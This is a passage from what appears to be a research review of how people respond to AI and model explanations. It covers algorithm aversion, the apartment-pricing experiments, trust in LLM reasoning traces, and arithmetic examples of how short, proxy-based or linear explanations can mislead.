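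Disagreement between annotators also limits what can be concluded from these correlations. The three annotators agreed closely on which explanation was more concise, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 between their answers, but the correlations for appropriateness were only 0.21 to 0.35. If people disagree this much about which explanation is appropriate, no single property of the explanations could predict their answers well. With only three annotators, it is unclear how typical those answers were.

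### When an algorithm seems too simple

An explanation can also make people less willing to follow a system because of what they learn about it. Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, asked 509 people to forecast the demand for ten products from sales in the previous ten periods. The participants made their own forecasts, then saw an algorithm's forecasts and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

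weight on advice = (first forecast − final forecast) / (first forecast − advice)

Someone who first forecasts 800 units, receives advice of 1,000 and settles on 900 has given the advice a weight of 50%.

All participants received the same forecasts as advice. One group was told only that an algorithm had produced them. A second group was told that the algorithm averaged the last ten periods. A third was told that it was a neural network and was given an explanation of its calculations. Both explanations were true, because the researchers had built a network whose forecasts matched the ten-period average for these products.

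| | No explanation | Average | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on advice | 49.3% | 36.5% | 55.6% |
| Stated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.65 | 6.36 | 4.64 |
| Complexity for the task (4 = appropriate) | Not asked | 3.02 | 4.55 |
| Average error of final forecast, in units | 111 | 135 | 107 |

The group that learned that the algorithm used an average understood it best but followed it least. An average of ten periods is a linear model that gives every input a weight of one tenth, so it is about as easy to understand as a model can be. It was also the best available forecast, because demand in the experiment varied around a constant level. Anyone who copied the advice exactly would have had an average error of 66 units. The participants did not know that demand was stable, so it was reasonable for them to suspect that an average might miss a trend.

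How complex people thought the algorithm should be mattered more than which algorithm they had read about. For each point by which people rated the algorithm below the appropriate complexity, they gave its advice about 15 percentage points less weight. Ratings above the appropriate level made no reliable difference. But people gave these ratings after their final forecasts, so some may have ignored the advice for another reason and then justified this by calling the algorithm too simple.

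*The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the published version of this research, reports several experiments and reaches the same conclusion. In what it calls a plateau curve, people use advice more as the algorithm's complexity approaches what they think the task needs, after which further complexity makes no difference. An earlier experiment by Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, reported in *Keep It Mystic?*, also found that explaining a simple but optimal forecasting algorithm improved understanding but reduced the use of its advice.

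The explanations in these experiments covered how a whole algorithm worked, so the results do not directly show how people react to a short post hoc explanation of one decision. Still, a loan officer who sees three factors may assume that the lender's model considers only three, and trust it less than if the list were longer. The explanation of the neural network also contained more material than the explanation of the average, which may account for some of the difference between those two groups.

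People's stated priorities suggest why an algorithm that seems crude would put them off. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 people for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. In a sample of 258 people representative of the United States, participants rated the importance of being able to understand various AI systems at an average of 3.70 on a five-point scale. Ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones.

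When people had to choose between accuracy and interpretability in AI systems, they tended to prefer accuracy. They moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate, for uses such as allocating vaccines and deciding whom to hire. Their preference for accuracy was somewhat stronger when the stakes were high. In the largest study, with 1,344 people, the effect of stakes was tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations. It was about twice as large in an earlier study where each participant compared high-stakes and low-stakes versions of the same use.

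The slider made the choice fairly easy, because an AI that is not at all accurate is useless however well it is explained. Real choices are more likely to involve giving up a few percentage points of accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues also note that their instructions described accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. The studies covered explainability in general, so they do not show whether people would give up accuracy for a shorter explanation. They do suggest that people will accept a system they can't follow if they think it is right more often. Participants in the forecasting experiment may have taken complexity as a sign of greater accuracy.

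### Explanations from language models

Language models usually explain their answers in prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether the length of an explanation affects how much people believe the answer. They had a model answer a question and then explain its answer, so the explanations were post hoc. Participants read the explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

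In the main experiment on length, 179 people each judged 40 answers. Some explanations were long, some gave a reason in as few words as possible, and some gave only the answer and a level of confidence. For multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. The researchers also varied the stated confidence between sure, somewhat sure and not sure.

People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with no reason, and more confident still when the explanation was long. The evidence for the first difference was stronger, but the second is a better test of length because both answers came with an explanation. Neither difference shows how many reasons people want, because the researchers controlled how much the models wrote, and a longer explanation may have contained more reasons, more detail about one reason or just repetition.

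The extra text in long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured how often a participant gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. Participants did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with statements that gave no reason, and the evidence favoured no difference between the two. Long explanations therefore raised confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

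Most participants could not check the answers themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they were right about as often as the models (51% for participants against 52% for GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% for Google's PaLM 2). People who know the subject might respond to the content of a long explanation instead of its length. Current models make fewer mistakes than these older ones, so extra confidence in them would be misplaced less often, but there is no obvious reason to think readers have stopped finding long explanations convincing.

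*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) gives less direct evidence about length. It studied explanations that a language model wrote for more and less sustainable options, and the researchers checked length only to rule it out as the cause of another result. Differences in word count did not reliably predict which option people chose. The odds ratio was 1.24, where 1 means no effect, and the 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.84 leaves room for a moderate effect. In two of the conditions, the explanations averaged 29 and 34 words, about as long as the short explanations in the study by Steyvers and colleagues and much shorter than the long ones. People's choices did depend on whether an explanation described a benefit or mentioned what other people choose.

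Readers also respond to some aspects of an explanation's content. *Trust Me on This* (2026) had people choose between pairs of answers and found that naming sources increased trust more than any other kind of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study by Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while inconsistencies in the text reduced their reliance on incorrect ones. A long explanation gives readers more reasons to believe an answer, but also more chances to notice a contradiction.

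### Liking an explanation and following advice

Some of these results conflict because the researchers measured different things. People can want an explanation, understand it and still follow the advice less. Haubitz and colleagues found this among 450 students on a management course, 94.9% of whom said they would want to know how an algorithm reached its advice. The students then chose which spare parts to stock, with help from an algorithm that repeatedly picked the part with the highest value for its weight. Those who learned how it worked followed its advice less often than those who did not, although its solutions were the best possible.

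People can also like explanations without accepting more of an AI system's advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants generally welcomed the explanations, and four of them linked explanations to greater trust or willingness to act on the advice. But participants did not accept significantly more of the advice or feel more confident in their decisions. Eye-tracking showed that they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to check.

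How much trust a study finds can depend on whether it asks people about an explanation or about the AI itself. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three kinds of support for checking an AI's answers: the full document, passages retrieved from it, and an explanation written by a language model. Participants did not trust the explanation more than the other two. But those who had it seemed to trust the AI that gave the answers more, and they accepted its answers more often.

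Stated preferences are therefore poor evidence of whether people will follow advice. People can want information about an algorithm and still think less of the algorithm after getting it, which helps to reconcile the forecasting experiments with the studies in which people liked more detail. Following advice is not a measure of good judgement either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive and narrative explanations made people rely more on predictions, largely when the predictions were wrong.

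Lombrozo's students favoured one disease, while Ramon's respondents favoured six factors. Differences in measurement can't explain this, because both groups chose between explanations. Differences between the tasks may explain it better. Lombrozo's pair of diseases replaced the single disease instead of adding to it. In one of Ramon's advertising questions, the long explanation mostly added to the short one, as Zemla's joined answers did, because the short one's three factors were broader versions of the long one's first three. Complexity matching could also contribute, since many people presumably expect a lender's software to be complicated.

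The way researchers present explanations may also affect which ones people accept. Ramon et al. and Blom et al. showed a short and a long explanation together, which makes it easy to see what the short one lacks. A loan applicant normally receives only one explanation and may not know that anything is missing. But participants in the language-model study saw one explanation for each answer and were still more confident when it was longer, so the effect of length does not depend entirely on side-by-side comparison.

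## Do simple explanations help people judge when a model is wrong?

A loan officer may accept a three-factor explanation and understand every number in it, yet still not notice that the lender's model has made a mistake. Researchers measure understanding, satisfaction and judgement separately. They test understanding by asking people to predict the model's output, and satisfaction by asking for ratings. To test whether an explanation improves judgement, they have to include cases where the model is wrong and see who goes along with it. A short list of weights should help people predict the output, since anyone can do the sum. It is less clear that the list should help them catch errors, because a correct calculation can still produce a wrong answer.

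### Two weights or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. Some had a model with two features and others a model with eight. Some could see the weights (a "clear" model) and others could not (a "black box"). Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same price, to the nearest $100,000, for every apartment but one. The two-feature model was:

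price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The model predicts $1,015,000 for a one-bathroom, 925-square-foot apartment that sold for $925,000. The weights in this study were the model itself, not a post hoc approximation, so the explanation was completely faithful. This makes the study a favourable test for sparse, linear explanations.

The researchers knew that the model had a weakness. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there were, although an extra bathroom is worth less in a small apartment. It priced a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms at $1,190,000, when the real price was $649,000. The researchers also invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced at $1,516,000.

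In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more, the last two of which were unusual. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. A comparison group had no model. The table shows approximate differences between groups, measured in standard deviations and converted from the main test statistics of all four experiments. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

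| Experiment | Predicting the model (two visible weights against the other versions) | Following it on ordinary apartments (two visible weights against eight hidden ones) | Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment (visible against hidden weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 0.9 better | No reliable difference (0.06) | 0.2 worse |
| 2: prices cut to a tenth | 1.0 better | No reliable difference (0.06) | 0.3 worse |
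| 3: own estimates first | Not asked | No reliable difference (0.09) | No reliable difference (0.01) |
| 4: no warning | Not asked | Not tested | 0.4 worse |
| 4: warning about the layout | Not asked | Not tested | No reliable difference (0.00) |

People who saw two weights were much better at predicting the model's output, but visible weights helped only when there were few of them. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst of the four groups at predicting the model's output, following the model and estimating prices.

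Understanding the two-feature model did not lead people to follow it more closely. With any version of the model, people estimated ordinary prices better than the comparison group did, but on average they would have done better still by copying the model's price. The first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model, so it could have missed a smaller one. People who saw the two-feature model's weights reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw an eight-feature model with its weights hidden (0.25 points more on a five-point scale), but this difference was not significant in the second experiment.

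Visible weights also made people worse at correcting the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment. Designers of transparent models usually hope for the opposite. The effect was small, but it appeared again when the researchers cut all prices to a tenth to resemble prices elsewhere in the country. For the real apartment with two bathrooms, people with visible weights did not stay reliably closer to the model's price, but their estimates were further from the true price in both experiments. The comparison group estimated that apartment's price more accurately than people who had a model.

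### Was there too much information?

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there was a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. This time, people who could see the model's weights corrected the large mistakes as well as anyone else. They still moved their estimates toward the model's predictions no more than people who had the eight-feature black box did.

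Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the change. One was information overload, meaning that people busy with the weights failed to notice the odd layout. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who could see the weights had guessed accurately, so the guess on their screen was far too high. Those who could not see the weights tended to assume, wrongly, that the model would allow for the odd layout, and they had guessed lower. Visible weights also strongly influenced people in a pilot study, where, after some practice with the two-weight model, participants' own first estimates were closer to its predictions even before they saw those predictions.

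The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half of the 800 participants saw a red message beside each of two odd apartments, saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take this into account. Visible weights again made people's corrections smaller when there was no message. With the message, the difference disappeared for the apartment in the table. For a stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the difference fell from about 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations and was no longer significant.

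This is good evidence that people who saw the weights tended to overlook the layout, but weaker evidence that they had too much information. Two weights and a constant are not much to read, and if the amount of information were the problem, eight weights should have done clearly more harm than two. In their earlier experiments, the researchers found that the number of features had no strong effect on how well people corrected the model's mistakes. People may have found the calculation convincing. Someone who has just seen three bathrooms multiplied by $350,000 has a reason to believe the high price, and a message telling them to consider the layout would weaken that reason too.

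Visible weights did help the researchers find the model's mistakes. They saw the large weight on bathrooms and worked out which apartments would expose the problem, which would have been harder with a black box. So a short list of weights can help someone who examines a model in advance, even if it does little for someone who judges one apartment at a time. The two-feature model may also have been at a disadvantage because participants could see six facts it ignored. Some may have found it too crude to follow, like the forecasters who learned that an algorithm was only an average.

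### Which kinds of length take the most time?

Some ways of lengthening an explanation make it much harder to follow than others. For *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online. Participants saw facts about an alien and a set of if-then rules, and had to say whether a recommendation of food or medicine followed from the rules. One rule might define a new concept, such as "windy", which applied if the alien was coughing or checking the news. Another might then recommend fruit and grains on a windy weekend.

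*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended the study to 900 recruits and two more tasks. In one, people worked out the recommendation themselves. In the other, they judged whether a recommendation would still be right, or still wrong, if one fact about the alien changed. The table shows how many seconds each addition slowed people down, on average, among those who answered correctly.

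| Addition to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues: food, medicine | Lage and colleagues: food, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One new concept | 8.4, 4.6 | 5.9, 6.0 |
| One more rule | 3.8, 3.3 | 1.0, 1.2 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.3, 1.7 | 1.6, 2.4 |
| One more repetition of a relevant fact | 2.4, 2.1 | 0.9, 1.9 |

New concepts slowed people down the most in both studies. Extra rules came next and repeated terms last, though that order is less certain. In the later study, an extra rule added about as much time as an extra repetition. Lage and colleagues ranked rules higher because they tested a wider range of them. Going from two to ten rules added about ten seconds, while going from two to five repetitions added a few seconds at most. The effect of repetition was not statistically significant in that study.

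People took longer when an explanation named a concept than when it spelled the concept out wherever it applied, by 12 to 15 seconds in the first study and 8 to 13 in the second. The researchers had expected naming to be quicker. A lender might shorten an explanation by replacing "two missed payments or a fall in income" with "unstable finances" and defining the term elsewhere. If these results carry over, the applicant would take longer to follow the shorter version. People might learn a term they see often, but every question in these studies was about a different alien.

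People were mostly more satisfied with explanations they could use faster. In the first study, each extra rule lowered their rating of the explanation by almost 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. In studies where people compare two versions, they prefer longer explanations, but here they had to use every explanation, were told to be accurate first and quick second, and learned nothing they wanted to know from the extra rules.

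Accuracy changed much less. In the medical version of the first study, it fell slightly with more rules and rose slightly with more new concepts, possibly because new concepts made people think more carefully. In the second study, none of the additions had a reliable effect on accuracy. Both studies excluded people who failed practice questions, including more than half the recruits in the second, so the remaining participants were probably better than average at following rules.

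These studies therefore show what slows down people who can use an explanation, but not what helps people catch a model's errors. A recommendation counted as wrong if it contradicted the rules, and participants couldn't tell whether the rules themselves were good for the alien. The apartment model's price for three bathrooms would have passed this kind of check.

### More agreement, whether or not the advice is right

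If explanations make people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, they will look helpful whenever the AI is more accurate than the person. Suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right about 79% of the time, so anything that makes the person defer more often will raise their score. If the two are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements, and deferring more often at random doesn't improve the person's score.

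Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only when the AI alone did better than both the person and the best team. They therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants, on three sets of tasks. People working with the AI were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. Explanations did not increase this gain, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

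Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* quotes a later analysis of more than 300 effect sizes, which similarly found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI perform together. An average like this can hide cases where explanations help and others where they do harm.

Explanations can also make people reject advice without improving their judgement. *When Should Humans Override AI?* (Gallaga) describes a study in which people overrode an AI's recommendation 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanation highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. A reader who objects to one item in a short list has a reason to distrust the model in general, but may still not know whether this particular recommendation is wrong.

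### People who work with models

Most participants in these experiments were non-experts, and people who build models might use explanations better. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested 119 machine-learning practitioners in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, with an average of more than three years' experience. The practitioners explored a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then answered five multiple-choice questions about it.

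One group had an ordinary programming notebook with hints and links to code but no built-in explanations. Two groups also had static charts of either an additive model's own curves or SHAP contributions. The last two groups had interactive dashboards from Microsoft and Google, built on the same kinds of explanation. People without explanation tools got 59% of the answers right. The groups with charts got 44% and 42%, and the groups with dashboards got 41% and 42%. Two of the five options counted as correct in every question, so random guessing would have scored 40%.

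However, people with the tools often picked wrong answers that looked right on the chart, rather than choosing at random. In one question, they saw how much each feature had raised or lowered the model's prediction for one person and had to work out the prediction. The right answer was an income above $50,000, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. One tempting wrong answer was based on the large negative starting value, and another on the person never having married. Both rely on one striking item instead of the whole sum. A reader can make this mistake with any list of weighted factors, however short or faithful it is.

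People who had the static charts rated their mental effort at 3.3 and 3.5 on a seven-point scale and spent about four minutes on the questions, compared with 4.2 and about twenty minutes for people without tools. The dashboards took more effort (4.5 and 4.7) without improving accuracy. Participants without tools wrote more of their own code and read more documentation, which may be why they did better. Kaur and colleagues think people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough. More experienced practitioners were slightly less likely to choose the answer that merely looked right on the chart, but they were not more thorough overall.

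Across all 119 people, those who were more confident in their answers tended to be less accurate, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). This may be partly because the group without tools was both more cautious and more accurate. The correlation does not show that making someone less confident would improve their answers. Each group had only 22 to 25 people, and the groups did not all use the same underlying model. The questions tested whether practitioners understood the model and its data, which is not quite the same as catching the model's mistakes.

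### Reasoning traces and two-sided arguments

A language model's explanation can be much longer than a list of weights. Some models write a long reasoning trace before they answer, and companies often show users only a summary of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested these formats on 125 high-school graduates, 25 for each format. Each participant judged the AI's answers to eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the answers were right, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

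One group saw only the answer. The other groups each saw the answer with one addition: the full trace, a summary of the trace, a separately written argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against the answer. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The last three columns show the percentage of correct judgements in each case, where guessing would give 50%.

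| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 80% | 47% | 47% |
| Full trace | 75% | 54% | 64% | 62% | 59% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 79% | 52% | 57% |
| Argument for | 74% | 58% | 77% | 61% | 51% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 62% | 64% | 57% |

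The paper concludes that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and its introduction states that they increased false trust compared with the answer alone. It defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was highest for the answer alone, at 47%, and ranged from 41% to 44% for the other formats. The full trace made people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones, which is an improvement in judgement. These results are therefore more favourable to explanations than the paper's summary of them or the finding of Bansal and colleagues.

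The evidence against one-sided arguments is stronger. People who saw only the argument for an answer had 1.7 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer as people who saw arguments for and against it (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.7). Overall accuracy was the same with both sides as with the full trace, about 60%. People who saw both sides were significantly more accurate than people who saw the answer alone, but little or no more accurate than people who saw the other explanations. With 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

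Participants' ratings of helpfulness did not match these results. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, the highest rate for any format. Yet a different model had written that argument after the answer was given, and it led people to accept more wrong answers than any other format. Participants rated the full trace lowest, at 57%, although the model had produced it while reaching its answer.

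When people found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Failing to follow an explanation may have been a useful warning. But participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

The best format also depended on how familiar people were with the problem. Those who said they knew the solution did best with the answer alone or the summary, and worst with arguments on both sides, which may have made them doubt something they had right. Those who thought they might solve the problem did best with arguments on both sides and were close to chance with the summary. Those who could not solve it did slightly better with the full trace than with the summary or arguments on both sides. These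 results are tentative because the paper does not report how many judgements are behind each one or test the differences between them. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025) found that traits such as openness also affected which kind of explanation helped people in a geography-guessing task.

The AI in the false-trust study was wrong half the time by design, and current models get far more problems of this kind right. If an AI were right 95% of the time and people accepted its answers at the rates the study found with the full trace, only about 4% of the answers they accepted would be wrong, but they would still accept more than half of its wrong answers.

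### Where understanding and judgement come apart

People can follow an explanation using only the information in it, but they usually need outside information to catch a mistake. The apartment model's weights showed exactly how it had reached $1,516,000, but to catch the mistake, people had to know that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment and think of that when judging the prediction. People who said they could already solve an exam problem had such outside information, and 80% of their judgements were correct without an explanation.

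A simple explanation can help when it leads people to use what they know. Suppose a model refuses someone a loan, and the loan officer knows that the applicant missed two payments while in hospital. If a short list of factors shows that missed payments counted heavily against the applicant, the officer can see that the hospital stay is relevant. In a list of thirty factors, the officer might overlook the missed payments. An officer who doesn't know about the hospital stay can follow the short list just as easily, but has no reason to question the refusal.

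## When does a simplified explanation mislead?

An explanation misleads when a reader who takes it at face value comes to believe something false about the model, even if every statement in the explanation is true. A short list helped the loan officer who knew about the hospital stay because it included missed payments. If the software had left them off, or had instead named a factor that usually goes with them, the officer would have had a neat explanation but a wrong idea of the model.

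Four small invented examples show how this can happen. They rely only on arithmetic, so they prove that explanations of this kind can mislead. How often real explanations mislead, and how many readers draw the false conclusion, are harder questions with much less evidence.

### Leaving factors out

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose score is above zero, and ten factors contribute to an applicant's score. Three of them raise it, by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The other seven each lower it by 0.09:

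0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 − 7 × 0.09 = 0.60 − 0.63 = −0.03

Suppose a lender refuses a loan and its software lists the three largest contributions to the decision as +0.30, +0.20 and +0.10. The applicant sees only reasons for approval. The numbers are correct, and so is the ranking, because each omitted factor is smaller in magnitude than any listed.

This applicant could at least infer from the refusal that something was missing from the list. If the seven hidden factors subtracted 0.08 each, the total would be +0.04 and the lender would approve the loan. The list would then be consistent with the decision, and a loan officer would probably mistake a very narrow approval for a comfortable one.

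When all the listed factors point the same way, the hidden factors can reverse the result only if they make up more than half of the total contribution, ignoring signs. Here they make up 0.63 out of 1.23, or 51%. In the credit-risk model with seventeen features, the top five accounted for 67.4% of the attribution on average. If all five pointed the same way for an applicant with that average share, the other twelve could not reverse the result. But if 40% favored approval and 27.4% opposed it, the remaining 32.6% could easily outweigh the difference of 12.6 percentage points.

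*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) measured how much of a deep network's behaviour a few features can reproduce. The last layer of such a network adds up weighted features computed by earlier layers, and the researchers kept only the five to ten with the largest weights. These reproduced most of the layer's behaviour if it had been trained to use few features, but fell short if it used many. In that case, accuracy on language tasks dropped to about 50%, close to guessing. A list of ten features can therefore be a good summary of one model and nearly useless for another, and the reader can't tell which from the list. The paper compares such lists to the "principal reason" explanations that lenders give, but it tested the model's overall behaviour, not the reasons for single decisions.

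Readers also shorten lists of factors themselves. In *CoAX* (2026), 20 students tried to predict an AI's verdicts from five attributes. When they had no explanation, they focused on fewer than five, and one student considered only one, assuming the others didn't matter. People tend to overlook absent causes, so they might also overlook factors omitted from a list, but the experiments on absent causes did not use lists like these.

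Adding more information does not necessarily help. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, which sounds good but is lower than the 94.8% that predicting a pass for everyone would have scored.

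The 83 online participants each judged eight candidates. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was true, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and accepted 89.3% of its mistakes, compared with 75.3%. Twelve of the 28 people in the first group mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either other group, but nobody fully worked out the rule.

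A complete explanation of this model would fit on one line. The long explanation misled people because it left out the two features that alone determined the model's output, and a short list that included them would have been much more useful. The case is deliberately extreme, and the researchers added several kinds of material at once, so it is unclear which raised people's trust.

### Naming a stand-in

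Suppose a model approves a loan whenever a feature P equals 1 and ignores everything else. Another feature, A, has the same value as P for 95 applicants in 100. The explanation "the model approves applicants when A equals 1" has 95% fidelity but omits P. If P is membership of a protected group and A is a postcode, a reader worried about discrimination would see no reason to object.

The explanation visibly fails only in the five cases where A and P differ, so a loan officer who handles one case at a time will usually see a case where it works. If A always equalled P, the officer could not detect the problem from any of the cases.

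*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) proved that an explanation can mislead even at a fidelity of 100%. In the proof, two features have identical values for everyone. The model's output depends on whether the second feature is at least zero, while the explanation applies the same test to the first. The two agree on every case, but the explanation cites a feature that the model never uses. A second theorem covers approximate matches, which are possible when the permitted features contain enough information to reconstruct the forbidden one. Neither theorem shows how common such explanations are in practice.

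Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested how people react to misleading explanations. They asked 47 law students who knew something about how judges decide bail which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the facts the students most wanted. They prepared three explanations of it as if-then rules, with fidelities between 97% and 99%. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

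| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Named | Not named | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Named | Named | 10% |
| Explanation | Not named | Not named | 70% |
| Explanation | Not named | Named | 88% |

Students who saw the most misleading explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw the model itself. That figure is very imprecise because each group had only about ten students. If one more student in the group that saw the model had trusted it, the figure would have been roughly half as large. The difference between 70% and 88% could also easily be due to chance. But the gap between the two groups that saw race and gender named and the two that did not is too large to dismiss, and the students' written reasons are consistent with it.

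The students had all read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but they were evidently misled anyway. Of six other students who could explore several explanations of the same model, only one trusted it. Lakkaraju and Bastani call the participants domain experts, which is fair for the law, although they were students, not practising lawyers or judges. The researchers chose them for their legal knowledge, not for any training in machine learning. The students could tell from that knowledge that a bail model should not use race, but not that this one did.

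This study shows that explanations designed to mislead people can succeed. It does not show how often ordinary software produces misleading explanations by accident. The rules were also neither linear nor very short, so the result concerns which features an explanation includes, not their number or how they are combined.

A faithful explanation can also leave readers unaware of what a feature stands for. In Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, 350 people in the United States judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model biased against women. The model used gender for some participants and the applicant's university for others, with women's colleges serving as a stand-in for gender. The explanations were bar charts of each feature's contribution to a simple additive model, so they accurately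 showed what the model used.

Charts that named gender made people more likely to recognise the model as unfair, but charts that named the university had no reliable effect. In both versions, people who saw the charts approved fewer women than those who did not. When the charts named gender, approval of men changed little. So even people who could see the unfairness did not correct for it. Decisions were more accurate with the charts, but the researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid less often, so copying the model's bias could improve accuracy.

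More faithful explanations would have solved the problem for the law students, because they would have named race and gender. They could not have helped the people judging loans, who already had faithful explanations and needed to know how the universities were related to gender.

### Factors that act together

Suppose a model's output is a × b, where a and b are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, independently of one another. There are four equally common cases:

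| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

A linear explanation would take the form c + u × a + v × b, where c is a constant and u and v are the weights. Its average squared error over the four cases is:

error = 1 + c² + u² + v²

This is smallest when c, u and v are all zero. The best linear explanation therefore gives both features zero weight and always predicts 0, which is no more accurate than a prediction made without knowing a or b. But changing either feature always reverses the output, so a reader who took the zero weights to mean that a and b don't matter would be completely wrong.

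The rule is easy to state, since the output is positive whenever a and b match. It has a sparse explanation but not a linear one, like the grouping of black triangles with white squares.

Popular methods would not give exactly zero for a single case, because they either don't weight all four cases equally or don't fit a line at all. When a and b are both +1, SHAP gives each a contribution of +0.5. When a is +1 and b is −1, it gives each −0.5. The contribution of a changes sign even though its value stays the same, and someone who sees only one of the lists can't know this.

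Interactions in real models are usually weaker than this, but an explanation that hides them can still mislead. In the earlier example, a lender deducts 20 points only from applicants with both a low income and a missed payment, and SHAP gives each factor −10. An applicant who reads this might expect to gain 10 points by catching up on payments, but would actually gain 20, and a higher income would then add nothing.

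*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) makes the same criticism of attributions that give each feature a single score. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) goes further, suggesting that users may conclude that the model evaluates each feature independently. This is a plausible inference, since people seem to find it easier to add effects one at a time than to combine them in other ways, but it is not a finding.

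### Slopes that hold only nearby

Suppose a model's output is x², and an explanation approximates it near x = 1 with the tangent line, 2x − 1. At x = 1.1, the line gives 1.20 and the model outputs 1.21. At x = 3, the line gives 5 and the model outputs 9. The error is (x − 1)², so it quadruples when the distance from x = 1 doubles.

The line describes the model well near x = 1 and misleads only a reader who extends it too far, which people who expect straight lines are likely to do. Even the students who had practised on a hill-shaped curve continued it much too straight beyond the examples they had seen.

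How far a reader can safely extend the line depends on how quickly the model's slope can change. If we knew that the slope never changes by more than 2 per unit of x, the output at x = 3 would have to be within 4 of the line's prediction, so between 1 and 9. Without a known limit like this, the output could be anything.

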